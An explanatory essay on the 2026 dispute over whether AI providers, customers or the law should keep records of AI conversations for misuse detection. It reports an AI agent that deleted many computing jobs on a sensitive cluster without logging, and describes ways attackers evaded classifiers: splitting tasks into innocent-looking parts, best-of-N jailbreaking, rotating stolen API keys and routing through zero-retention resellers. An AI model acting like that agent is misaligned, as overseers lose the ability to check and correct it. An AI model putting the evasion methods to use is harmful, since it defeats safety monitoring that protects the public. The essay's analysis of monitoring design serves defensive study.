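In 2026 a public dispute began over who should keep such records. Anthropic decided that it could not safely sell its most capable models without storing what customers did with them. Some customers refused, and OpenAI offered them an alternative. People now defend four positions: the provider should keep conversations for a fixed period, the provider should keep nothing, the customer should keep conversations while software checks them, or the law should set the rules.

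### The dispute of 2026

On February 19, Anthropic set a data retention goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets with dates. The company already offered many customers zero data retention (ZDR), but it wrote that doing so for everyone "would greatly hamper our efforts to detect misuse attempts". It promised an internal report on which customers should get which policy and how ZDR could stay safe as models improved. It finished the report on March 29. On May 5 it announced that it would set no further deadline because it had begun "a major project" on retention for certain future models, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*. The report stayed internal, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence supported the decision.

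Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, together with the 30-day rule. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but more safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons work. Only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. A company with ZDR had to turn retention on to use either model, but it could do so in one workspace (a separate area of its account) and keep ZDR in the others. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned businesses that using such a model voids a negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic, and that they could not opt out.

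The next day, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers assessed the rule. The company was worried about customer data and confidential information reaching Anthropic. It told staff to use Microsoft's alternatives, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. Meanwhile, other companies could buy the model through Microsoft's cloud business, among other channels.

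The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, which lose their value if a model has seen the answers in training. To protect its test questions, the foundation requires a zero-retention agreement from every provider whose models it tests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in Andrew Ng's newsletter The Batch, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 and said it would post results if it could get them without handing over the questions.

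Nobody has published a count of the customers who refused. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a later article in Ng's newsletter, mentions only "many businesses". The effect is also hard to measure because Anthropic soon suspended access to Fable 5 worldwide. The suspension began on June 12 after a US government directive, as Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Evaluates Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported, and ended later in the summer.

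In a risk report of August 14, Anthropic called the rule essential for catching sophisticated attacks, even though it expected the decision to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and to endanger its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

Five days later, OpenAI announced that it would not follow and promised to keep offering ZDR on its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find misuse across several requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI did not dispute Anthropic's description of the danger. According to Axios, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

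The day after OpenAI's announcement, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff wrote on X that his company was preparing something similar. "It looks like we've arrived at both the same conclusion - and the same solution," he wrote, as quoted by The Stack.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, it officially introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which let customers store conversation records in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software checks them. Anthropic says this gives protection equivalent to zero data retention (ZDR) while still letting the company police malicious use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Eligible customers got ZDR on the Fable models until the system was ready.

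The timing suggests that Anthropic, which had worried openly about competitors, was responding to OpenAI. But Anthropic had also consulted many customers on the design, which probably took longer than two weeks. The 30-day rule still applies to ZDR customers unless Anthropic has notified them that they are eligible for the exemption.

### The provider keeps conversations for a fixed period

Anthropic has made the fullest case for retention by the provider, though it now exempts some customers. The provider built the model, chooses who may use it, and will have to explain itself if someone uses it in an attack. It is also the only party that handles every customer's traffic. If hackers spread an intrusion over forty accounts at six companies, each company sees a few technical questions. Only the provider could notice that the questions from all forty accounts concern the same target, and it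 will struggle to notice this if it deletes each request after answering. In its May roadmap, Anthropic wrote that it had already seen coordinated, sophisticated efforts to use its systems for espionage, and that stopping them can require investigating patterns across many users.

Retention may also protect the customers who object to it. If a thief steals an access key from a company with ZDR, the provider deletes the thief's requests along with the company's own. Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts or keys against the customer's own systems, data and employees. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's summary of the company's report. "Several" is vague, and customers can't tell from it how many such attacks Anthropic caught without stored conversations.

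Stored text also lets a company repair its own mistakes. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic let the outside firms that supply human feedback use its models without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of their flags, so no suspicious request reached a reviewer. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it could check for misuse only because it had kept the transcripts. It ran a model over them, which flagged 62 transcripts, excluding deliberate tests, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in those.

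An AI agent working for an Anthropic employee deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because nobody had logged the agent's activity. Both incidents are good evidence that records are useful. They are weaker evidence that the provider should hold everyone's records, because they involved Anthropic's own staff and contractors, who have less claim to confidentiality than a law firm's clients.

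Anthropic also says that, by default, none of its employees can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one for a reason such as an automated flag, and they cannot alter or suppress the log that records each access. Anthropic has promised not to train on the data.

Some customers supported the rule from the start. Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* reproduces endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. Stripe's security chief praised Anthropic for its transparency about data handling. But in September Stripe welcomed the chance to keep its conversation logs in its own cloud environment, so its support for monitoring in June evidently did not mean that it preferred Anthropic to hold them.

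A provider also sees only its own customers' conversations, so Anthropic can't see what a hacker asks ChatGPT. As de Mello Barreto points out, malicious users can move to another company's model after a ban, or use several models at once to avoid detection. Keeping conversations longer at one provider does little to address this problem.

### The provider keeps nothing and looks only under legal process

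A lawyer can't give up a client's secrets to make the AI industry safer, because the secrets belong to the client. A short retention period and a small team of reviewers therefore don't solve the problem for customers bound by professional secrecy.

Ng's newsletter warns regulated businesses that a provider's promise not to train on their data is weaker than a promise not to store it. A provider that stores conversations without training on them can still lose them to a hacker or have to give them to a court. When a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats in its litigation with The New York Times, OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never stored their data.

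The newsletter also objects that the provider decides what counts as misuse. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had disclosed its specific criteria for judging something a cyberattack or "unsafe". Anthropic can flag a conversation at its own discretion, keep it for up to two years and let approved reviewers read it. A drug company asking how a toxin affects the lungs therefore can't know in advance whether a reviewer will read its question. Even if the company knew the current criteria, Anthropic could later change them.

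Providers have a reason to be vague about what triggers a flag, since a precise description would help attackers avoid one. Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap for this reason. But the vagueness leaves customers worse off, because they have to trust a rule they can't read.

Ng's newsletter prefers the standard it associates with large cloud companies. They store enormous amounts of customer data, and the newsletter expects them not to look at it unless a warrant, court order or other predictable legal process requires it. This description is generous, since Google Cloud has abuse logs. The newsletter discloses that Ng sits on the board of Amazon, one of the largest cloud companies. Its argument does not depend on cloud companies always meeting the standard, because the point is to have a judge apply rules that customers can read and challenge, instead of an AI company applying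 rules it wrote for itself.

US law does not hold AI providers to this standard. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' access to their users' communications, with exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business and protecting the provider's own rights and property. Providers usually seek consent through their privacy policies, though de Mello Barreto notes that critics often question whether this is legally enough. Courts have been stricter with the government. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that emails stored by a provider deserve more constitutional protection than traditional business records. The ruling restricts police and does not prevent providers from scanning emails themselves.

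This view contains a tension over whether the provider should store conversations. If it keeps nothing, investigators with a warrant can't get last month's conversations and can at best ask it to record a suspect from now on. If it keeps everything but promises to look only under legal process, investigators can get past conversations, but those conversations are again exposed to hackers and to other people's lawsuits. A hospital worried mainly about leaks should therefore want deletion, while a company worried mainly about arbitrary review might accept storage under a strict rule about access.

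Legal process also requires a suspect, so an AI company that waited for a court order would produce no leads on people whom nobody was already investigating. It could still run classifiers on each request as it arrives, as OpenAI does under ZDR, but it would miss any misuse those classifiers can't detect from a single request.

### The customer keeps the records while software monitors them

Many of the companies that disliked the 30-day rule did not object to monitoring. Large employers have long watched for insiders who steal data, and Anthropic found that they wanted help extending this to AI agents. It spoke with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. It also spoke with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. According to Anthropic,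 these customers mostly objected to where the records would go and who would read them.

Storing sensitive data with a new supplier creates work even if nothing leaks. A company may have to notify all its customers, amend their contracts and fit the supplier into its rules for storage and audits. It can avoid much of this by keeping the logs in a cloud account it already uses. Rules also tightly restrict who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and companies in these fields already have staff with the right training and clearance to review them.

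The customer's own staff may also be better at judging flagged conversations. If a bank employee asks Claude to analyze malware, the bank's security team can quickly find out whether that is part of the employee's job, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to guess from the conversation.

Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped with the design, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* attributes the statement to the bank's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma. Another customer told Anthropic that the arrangement would let it use AI in regulated parts of its business where it couldn't before. OpenAI's preview drew similar praise. CDO Magazine quotes Sunil Agrawal, the security chief of the software company Glean, on the importance of companies keeping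 control of their data.

These endorsements come from customers who worked with the companies or publicly welcomed their announcements, so they are poor evidence that the systems catch attackers. They are better evidence of what customers will accept, which also matters for safety. If a bank rejects Fable 5 because of the retention rule and switches to a less closely monitored model, Anthropic can't detect misuse there, and someone else has to find it.

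OpenAI and Anthropic give the provider different roles after a flag. OpenAI plans to receive the type and severity of the activity, without the text, and can use that to decide whether to act against the account. Customers can investigate the alert using their own records and choose whether to share them in an appeal. Anthropic's fully automated option sends the flag to the customer, whose own staff handle it.

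Leaving the review to the customer works well when the culprit is a thief with a stolen key or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to stop them. It works badly when the customer is the culprit, since a front company set up by a hacking group is unlikely to investigate itself. Vetting customers before they join reduces this risk, and both companies limit their systems to eligible customers. But a company can pass a check and turn to crime later. With OpenAI's signal, the provider at least learns that something is wrong, although it then has to decide whether to ban a paying customer without seeing what happened.

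Critics who want no records at all don't get that, because Anthropic's system still requires customers to store data that its software can monitor, as The Stack noted in September. Ng's newsletter likewise distinguished between "our employees can't see it" and "our systems can't see it" when discussing both companies. The provider's software has to unlock and read a conversation to scan it, wherever it is stored. The newsletter complained that neither company had explained how this would work or published an independent audit.

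Customer custody also leaves out most AI users. Someone with a personal ChatGPT account has no security team to receive alerts and usually no cloud storage of their own. OpenAI designed its system for eligible business and API customers and left its consumer settings unchanged. So when a person asks Claude about a medical problem, the provider still keeps the conversation, even if the person's employer has negotiated better terms.

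### The law requires records or reports

Anthropic imposed its retention rule and relaxed it within three months, and each time customers learned the new terms from the company. Supporters of legislation would rather have lawmakers set the terms. De Mello Barreto, writing for the Institute for Law & AI more than a year before the dispute, argued that governments "should not shy away from carefully designed oversight". He would limit it to catastrophic misuse, meaning the making of biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or national security. He thinks these risks could justify government-mandated monitoring, but he does not present a finished bill.

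He argues for reporting mainly because a ban at one company doesn't protect the others. If Anthropic bans someone for trying to design a pathogen, that person can open an account with another company the same day. A central body that received reports could warn other developers and learn from failed attempts, which rarely reach the press. When he wrote, AI providers had legal ways to report urgent threats to the authorities but no clear duty to do so.

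The simplest model is the US law on child sexual abuse material. Online services must report the material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but they have no duty to search for it. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have created a comparable rule for AI, requiring developers to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

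The obvious weakness of a pure reporting law is that a company can avoid reporting by not looking. In the simplified version of Takáts's model, regulators can fine a bank for failing to report crimes it should have noticed. If the law covers only what a company actually finds, the expected fine for a company that never looks is zero, while each discovery brings paperwork, legal risk and perhaps bad publicity. Although banks under the Bank Secrecy Act have an incentive to report too much, AI companies under a pure reporting law would have an incentive to avoid discovering misuse, for example by adopting zero data retention.

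De Mello Barreto compares Meta's public Facebook feeds, where the company finds and reports child abuse material, with WhatsApp, where default encryption prevents it from seeing messages. AI companies could similarly make themselves unable to see conversations by running models on users' own devices, or by using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. The comparison has limits, because Meta's encryption also protects honest users, and a company may want it for that reason alone. Companies also sometimes choose to look for misuse. OpenAI scans for child abuse material even under zero data retention (ZDR), although the law he describes doesn't require it to search.

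Lawmakers could remove the incentive not to look by requiring companies to search users' conversations, but a court may then treat the searches as the government's own, and the Fourth Amendment would apply. US appeals courts have upheld the child abuse law largely because it leaves companies free not to look. "Mandated reporting is different than mandated searching," the Ninth Circuit wrote in *United States v. Rosenow*. But leaving companies free not to look also makes a reporting law easy to evade.

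Compulsory record-keeping offers a way around this. In *Shultz*, the Supreme Court did not treat it as a search. A similar duty for AI companies would preserve evidence even at a company that preferred not to look. It would also end ZDR for the conversations it covered. De Mello Barreto thinks courts might find a blanket requirement suspect.

He suggests several safeguards to make a narrower law defensible:

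- Automated systems would look only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse.
- Companies could not send the government unflagged conversations in bulk.
- They would delete the collected data after a set period unless a warrant preserved it.
- Police could not use it for anything except preventing catastrophic harm, even if they came across another crime.
- Independent boards would check that the monitoring did not spread to new purposes.
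- Users could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data.

He argues that a law with these limits could protect privacy better than the present arrangement, in which each company interprets its own policy and may give officials more than it has to. The law would also give users rights that no contract with an AI company currently guarantees. His proposal addresses part of the complaint in Ng's newsletter, since a legislature would define the misuse in public and a provider could not quietly redefine it.

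The safeguards have drawbacks, however. Compulsory scanning, even for a short list of signs, again raises the question of whether the government is ordering a search. A system that keeps only flagged conversations would also lose the harmless-looking requests that Anthropic wants to compare. The restriction to catastrophic misuse may not last, since reporting under the Bank Secrecy Act grew far beyond the problems that led Congress to pass that law.

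Anthropic also sees some role for the law. In its roadmap, the company calls for requirements that get stricter as the risk increases, including stronger incident reporting. It suggests that the regulation of finance or nuclear energy may eventually be a closer model for AI rules than today's approach to software.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether detecting misuse requires storing conversations, and for how long. OpenAI and Anthropic both believe that checking requests one at a time misses serious attacks. That belief justifies keeping some conversations, but not necessarily for a month. Douglas wrote that unusual activity is much easier to detect over "hours or days of behaviour". If most attacks show up within two days, Anthropic could cut its retention period from 30 days to two and lose little ability to detect them. But if investigators often learn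 about an attack from a victim weeks later, even 30 days may be too short.

The harm from a mistaken flag depends on who receives it. If the flag is on a law firm's chat, privileged text goes to an outsider under provider retention and to a colleague under customer custody. Under a reporting law, a mistaken flag could put an innocent person in a government database. An error rate that a company's own security team can tolerate could therefore be unacceptable in a system that reports people to the police.

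Supporters of monitoring and supporters of deletion also make different assumptions about how people behave when they know someone may read their conversations. If users behave as before, monitoring mainly harms the people it wrongly flags. If they stop asking about an illness or a legal problem, monitoring also does harm that isn't included in a count of flags. Microsoft and the ARC Prize Foundation did change their behavior because of retention, but they were organizations following confidentiality rules, so their decisions are weak evidence of how a worried person with a private question would act.

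Once a provider stores conversations to catch hackers, the police, a divorce lawyer or a thief may also want them. Moving the logs to the customer changes who has to defend them, but they can still leak. According to Ng's newsletter, neither company had addressed whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs held on a customer's servers.

The last disagreement is over whether better engineering can remove the conflict. If software can detect attacks across many conversations without exposing those conversations to anyone at the provider, the case for keeping them on Anthropic's servers becomes much weaker. So does the objection of customers who mainly fear outside readers. But encryption would not settle who decides what the software looks for. A customer who distrusts Anthropic's definition of misuse will still distrust it if the software applies it inside the customer's own cloud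 account.

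## Whether detection needs stored conversations, and for how long

Anthropic and OpenAI agree that checking requests one at a time misses some serious misuse. Anthropic also argues that effective detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time", and it has set that period at 30 days for its strongest models. Published cases give good support for comparing requests with one another, weaker support for keeping the full text to do so, and almost none for choosing 30 days over 10 or 90.

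### What a single request can hide

Language models don't retain earlier requests, so a chatbot normally sends the whole conversation so far each time the user sends a message. A classifier that reads one request may therefore have access to hours of conversation, but not to what the same person asked in a separate conversation or from another account.

The simplest way to exploit this is repetition. In best-of-N jailbreaking, as Anthropic describes it, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. The version that works is almost by definition one that the safeguards classified as harmless. The failed attempts expose the attacker, but only if the provider has some record of them.

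Attackers also divide a task into innocent-looking parts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an Iranian hacker who built spying software this way. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the hacker broke the project into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. A group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets also split its work so that no single session revealed the purpose.

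Others spread their work over many accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake political news. The Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning for training its own models, with nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak.

Stolen credentials are even harder to spot, because the attacker looks like a legitimate customer. A French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen API keys, the passwords that let a company's software call the model. The hacktivist switched between keys so the attacks would blend in with the owners' normal traffic. A classifier might still flag a particular request, but only a comparison with the owner's usual behavior would suggest that the key was stolen.

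However, several people in the same report revealed their misuse in a single conversation. The Bangladeshi operator's program was called "fake_news_3.py". A Russian procurement manager sent price inquiries that looked ordinary individually, but also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Iranian propagandists who hid their location with VPNs told Claude which state institutions they worked for. A better classifier could have caught some of this by reading one conversation at a time, so these cases are weak evidence that detection needs stored conversations.

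### How Anthropic found the known cases

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known case. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to spy on about 30 organizations and broke into a handful. The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent.

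According to Anthropic, "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, several per second. This is good evidence for detection that looks across requests, but a count of requests would have shown much of the pattern. The content of the requests probably mattered more afterwards, when Anthropic had to identify the targets and warn them. Anthropic's report gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic needed 30 days of records or only two.

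The 2026 report covers many more cases, though it often leaves out how an investigation began.

| Case | How Anthropic found it | Reported duration |
|---|---|---|
| Data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters group | Not stated | About three weeks on one stolen key |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Not stated | One month on stolen keys |
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | Tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner | Not stated, with daily output |
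| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Not stated, over several sessions |
| Drone swarm software in Russia | Internal investigation | From mid-May 2026 |
| Virus research through a covert reseller | Classifier blocked one request | Resumed within days of a ban |
| Bird flu research from an unsupported region | Not stated | Several weeks |
| Alibaba's copying of Claude | Account metadata and classifiers, Anthropic's usual methods for such campaigns | May to July 2026 |

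Anthropic credits outside tips for two of the nine influence operations in the report, and its own detections or investigations for the other seven. A tip about an operation that has already ended is of little use if the provider has deleted the records. But the radio operation was producing propaganda every day, so Anthropic could have started recording when the tip arrived and still gathered plenty of evidence.

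Metadata was important in several cases. Anthropic uses it to identify proxy services, which resell access to Claude through large numbers of fake accounts. It also found that one account that had drafted a grant application on poxviruses shared internet addresses with accounts it had already banned. Some evidence was public. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, and on one day in September 2025 they published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other.

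The virus research case is the strongest argument for keeping content. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Investigators then found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through a zero data retention (ZDR) service to hide the content. Anthropic learned much of what the platform was doing because its developers also used Claude through accounts without ZDR. After the bans, the operator returned within days, and its customers kept reaching Claude through partners with ZDR.

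A check on a single request flagged the activity in that case, but on its own it would have revealed only one grant application, not the business behind it. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have had military uses. A provider that deletes each request after answering it can't run a search like that.

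These cases have two weaknesses as evidence for the 30-day rule. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and they exclude attacks that nobody detected. In a broader sample, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and attributed the bans to a combination of automated safeguards and investigations. We can't tell from this how many of the 832 a classifier that reads one request at a time would have missed.

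Only one case of misuse in the 2026 report, a case of copying, involved the Fable or Mythos models, the only ones the rule covers. Anthropic caught the rest on models under its older terms. The cases therefore show that its ordinary logs are useful, but they provide little evidence of what it gains by also storing the conversations of vetted companies that had ZDR.

### What a provider could store instead

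A provider could delete the text and keep something less revealing, such as counts, classifier scores or embeddings.

Account-level counters record how many requests an account sends, how many the model refuses, and which countries they come from. Three hundred refusals in an hour would reveal best-of-N jailbreaking without anyone reading a prompt. Counters would also have shown the speed of the Chinese espionage campaign. They work badly against someone who works slowly or who divides the work among 29 accounts, unless the provider can link those accounts through a shared payment card or internet address.

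Classifier scores contain a little information about a conversation's content. If an account's requests score slightly high for malware every day for three weeks, the total may justify a closer look. But a score covers only what the classifier was built to detect at the time. The Russian manager's price inquiries would probably have scored close to zero for weapons work, so adding up the scores wouldn't have helped. A provider that keeps only scores also can't recheck old conversations with a better classifier. Anthropic needed the transcripts to check the 133 million exchanges it had left unmonitored.

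An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. With embeddings, software could detect that forty accounts are all asking about the same unusual kind of industrial controller, but it couldn't easily distinguish a hacking group from students doing the same exercise. Embeddings also offer less privacy than they appear to, because software can sometimes reconstruct much of a short text from its embedding.

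All three lose the most when someone has to check a flag. If the system OpenAI has previewed, which withholds the text, reported a severe biology alert at a drug company, the alert would be the same whether the company was developing a vaccine or making a virus more dangerous. Anthropic became suspicious of the chikungunya application because of which traits the researchers wanted to change and because they planned to do the work at a military institute, and a severity score includes neither detail.

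The provider also needs text to warn victims, since a high malware score doesn't identify the company under attack.

A provider could combine these methods by keeping counters and scores for months but text for only a few days, unless the account starts to look suspicious. It would lose the text from the early part of a slow campaign, but it would hold far fewer innocent conversations at any one time. Anthropic already does something similar after 30 days, when it deletes ordinary conversations and keeps flagged ones.

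### How much a longer period adds

A simple model helps show what an extra day of storage is worth. Suppose that two requests look suspicious only when software compares them, and that they fall at random within a campaign of *T* days. The provider deletes each record after *W* days. Both requests are on file together only if they are at most *W* days apart. When *W* is less than *T*, the chance of this is

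1 − (1 − *W*/*T*)²

The squared term is the chance that the gap between the two requests is longer than *W*.

| Records kept for | 30-day campaign | 90-day campaign | 180-day campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| 7 days | 41% | 15% | 8% |
| 30 days | 100% | 56% | 31% |
| 60 days | 100% | 89% | 56% |
| 90 days | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Storing conversations for 30 days gives a 56 percent chance of having both requests from a 90-day campaign on file. Extending storage to 60 days adds 33 percentage points, and extending it to 90 days adds only 11 more, because few pairs of requests lie at opposite ends of a campaign. Each extension adds the same number of stored conversations, so a provider that moves from 30 to 60 days doubles what a thief could steal.

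The model makes short retention look worse than it is, because most campaigns involve many more than two requests. If *n* requests fall at random within the campaign, the chance that at least two of them are on file together is

1 − (1 − (*n* − 1)*W*/*T*)ⁿ

as long as (*n* − 1)*W* is less than *T*. With ten requests over 90 days, even a two-day record gives an 89 percent chance, compared with 4 percent for two requests. One matching pair may not be enough to recognize an attack, but an agent that sends several requests per second leaves thousands of them within an hour. Long retention therefore matters mainly for slow campaigns that use the model rarely.

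Both formulas assume that attackers don't plan around the deletion date. Retention periods are public, so a patient group could wait 31 days between steps, though this would slow the group a great deal, which is a benefit. The formulas also assume that the software recognizes related requests whenever they are still stored, which is optimistic.

The biggest omission is that misuse may be discovered late. Suppose a 90-day campaign ends and a victim complains 20 days later. A provider that keeps records for 30 days still has the last ten days of the campaign but has lost the first 80. A provider that detects misuse with its own software can keep records for less time than one that waits for tips.

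Investigations also take time, as the ten days in 2025 showed. Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. If it works, Anthropic will need less time to examine its records, but it will still need some memory of requests made weeks apart.

### What Europe's retention law achieved

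No AI provider appears to have published detection rates for different retention periods. The closest real-world test was the European Union's 2006 Data Retention Directive, which required telecommunications companies to keep telephone and internet traffic and location data for six months to two years. That is much longer than the 30 days usual for AI providers, but shorter than the five years for which US banks keep records. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive in 2014.

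Governments collected little evidence on whether data retention worked. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation report on the Data Retention Directive (Directive 2006/24/EC)*, only nine member states could provide the full statistics that the directive required. Ten sent details of specific cases in which the data had proved necessary.

Germany began retention in 2008, and its Constitutional Court annulled the law in March 2010. The justice ministry asked the Max Planck Institute to study whether the annulment had left gaps in the protection against crime. The institute, whose conclusions appeared in English about a decade later (Max Planck Institute, 2022), found no sign that retention had changed clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes that police solve. Rates in 2008, when the stored data was generally available, didn't stand out from those in 2007 or 2009 for any type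 of crime the institute examined. Switzerland had stored such data for about ten years and did not solve systematically more crimes than Germany.

The German magazine Der Spiegel suggested that the study had been written to order. The researchers replied in a press release, the Max Planck Institute's *Schutzlücken durch den Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung* (2012), that the magazine had shortened and misinterpreted the events.

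The study itself gives better reasons for caution. While the law was in force, a temporary court order blocked almost all access to the stored data in computer crime cases, so the study could not fully test retention where it should have helped most. Clearance rates are also an insensitive measure, because police record so many thefts and minor frauds that solving a few more murders or hacking cases would hardly change the overall rate. Judging AI monitoring by its effect on cybercrime as a whole would raise the same problem.

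German investigators disagreed with the statistics. They told the Max Planck Institute that nothing could adequately replace records once a company had deleted them, and that the worst gap was in IP addresses, which identify internet connections. One compared the internet to road traffic without license plates. Victims of phishing and online fraud often reported the crime only after companies had deleted the data. This is the late-discovery problem again, although the investigators lacked IP addresses, not the content of messages.

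Quick deletion also led some investigators to request data immediately, before they had narrowed down their suspects. Others sometimes turned to wiretaps, which are more intrusive. An AI provider with a very short retention period might similarly preserve many conversations at the first hint of trouble, including some that it would have ruled out given another week.

Later research is more favorable to retention. *Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies* (Maennig and Wilhelm, 2023) compared 147 regions in 12 European countries, which introduced and abolished retention at different times. A standard statistical model showed crime rising slightly after retention began, while a newer method showed it falling, but only after at least a year. Maennig and Wilhelm had good reason to prefer the newer method, because the standard one can reverse the sign of an effect when laws start at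 different times. The result is still somewhat suspect because its direction depends on the method, and the 147 regions provide fewer independent observations than their number suggests because all the regions of a country change their law together.

A more recent version of this work, the University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026), covers 11 countries. It reports that property crime, including fraud, was 7 to 8 percent lower two years after retention began, while violent crime did not change significantly. Clearance rates rose only slightly, so the researchers attribute most of the fall to deterrence, which they think may fade as criminals adapt. Deterrence would explain how retention could have reduced some crimes even though the Max Planck Institute found no change in clearance rates.

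For AI providers, the European evidence suggests that stored data may deter some people even if investigators seldom use it. It doesn't show that anyone needs the text of conversations, because the directive covered only metadata. It also doesn't support any particular retention period. Some of the German investigators warned that criminals who understood the technology could choose telephone companies that deleted their records quickly. AI users can also choose their provider, or do without one.

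### Misuse that moves to open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately. No provider receives the prompts or can ban the user. If all serious attackers switched to these models, retention rules would help catch only careless criminals, while still burdening hospitals and law firms.

Some evidence supports this. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the account stopped further programming but not the surveillance. The operator behind the chikungunya case changed its software to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if certain prompts reached Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of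 AI* (2025) noted that the people it banned were increasingly using several AI models.

The usual reply is that attackers want the strongest models, which are still hosted. The consultant in Mali had local models available and still used Claude for the engineering. A Chinese military researcher who ran a private model on an internal network also used Claude to build software for attacking air defenses. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed, and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. These people accepted extra trouble and risk for access to a hosted model, but anyone who had moved entirely to private models wouldn't appear in Anthropic's report.

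Attackers may also move to another hosted model before they try an open one. The Chinese lab Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, because it considered their safeguards weaker. Such a move can still reduce the danger. Classifiers on Anthropic's better models confined the bird flu researcher to its weakest ones, which the company estimated gave only limited help. But in both cases blocking was the obstacle rather than stored conversations.

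Hosted models' lead in any particular skill is also temporary, because a later open-weight model may match what only a hosted one can do today. Copying hosted models shortens that lead. Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train three generations of its Qwen models, and several of the Chinese labs in Anthropic's report publish their models' weights. Anthropic's safeguards don't carry over to the copies. By exposing these copying campaigns, which involve thousands of accounts, cross-request detection can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities to models that nobody monitors.

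Once anyone can download a model as good as a hosted one, an attacker who loses an account can switch to the downloadable model with little disadvantage. The provider's records may still help police or victims, but they do little to prevent the next attack. The case for compulsory retention is therefore strongest for a company's newest and most capable models and weakens as those models age.

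## False alarms and who bears them

Storing conversations longer gives software more of them to compare, but nearly all the extra ones come from people doing nothing wrong. When a crime is rare, even an accurate classifier flags mostly innocent people.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a provider checks 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. These numbers are illustrative because outsiders don't know the real ones. The classifier produces 950 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. Its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is about 1 percent, even though it classifies about 99.9 percent of all conversations correctly.

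Now suppose a better model or a person reviews every flag, keeping 90 percent of the correct ones and 1 percent of the false ones. That leaves 855 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. Precision rises to 46 percent, but the system now misses 145 malicious conversations instead of 50.

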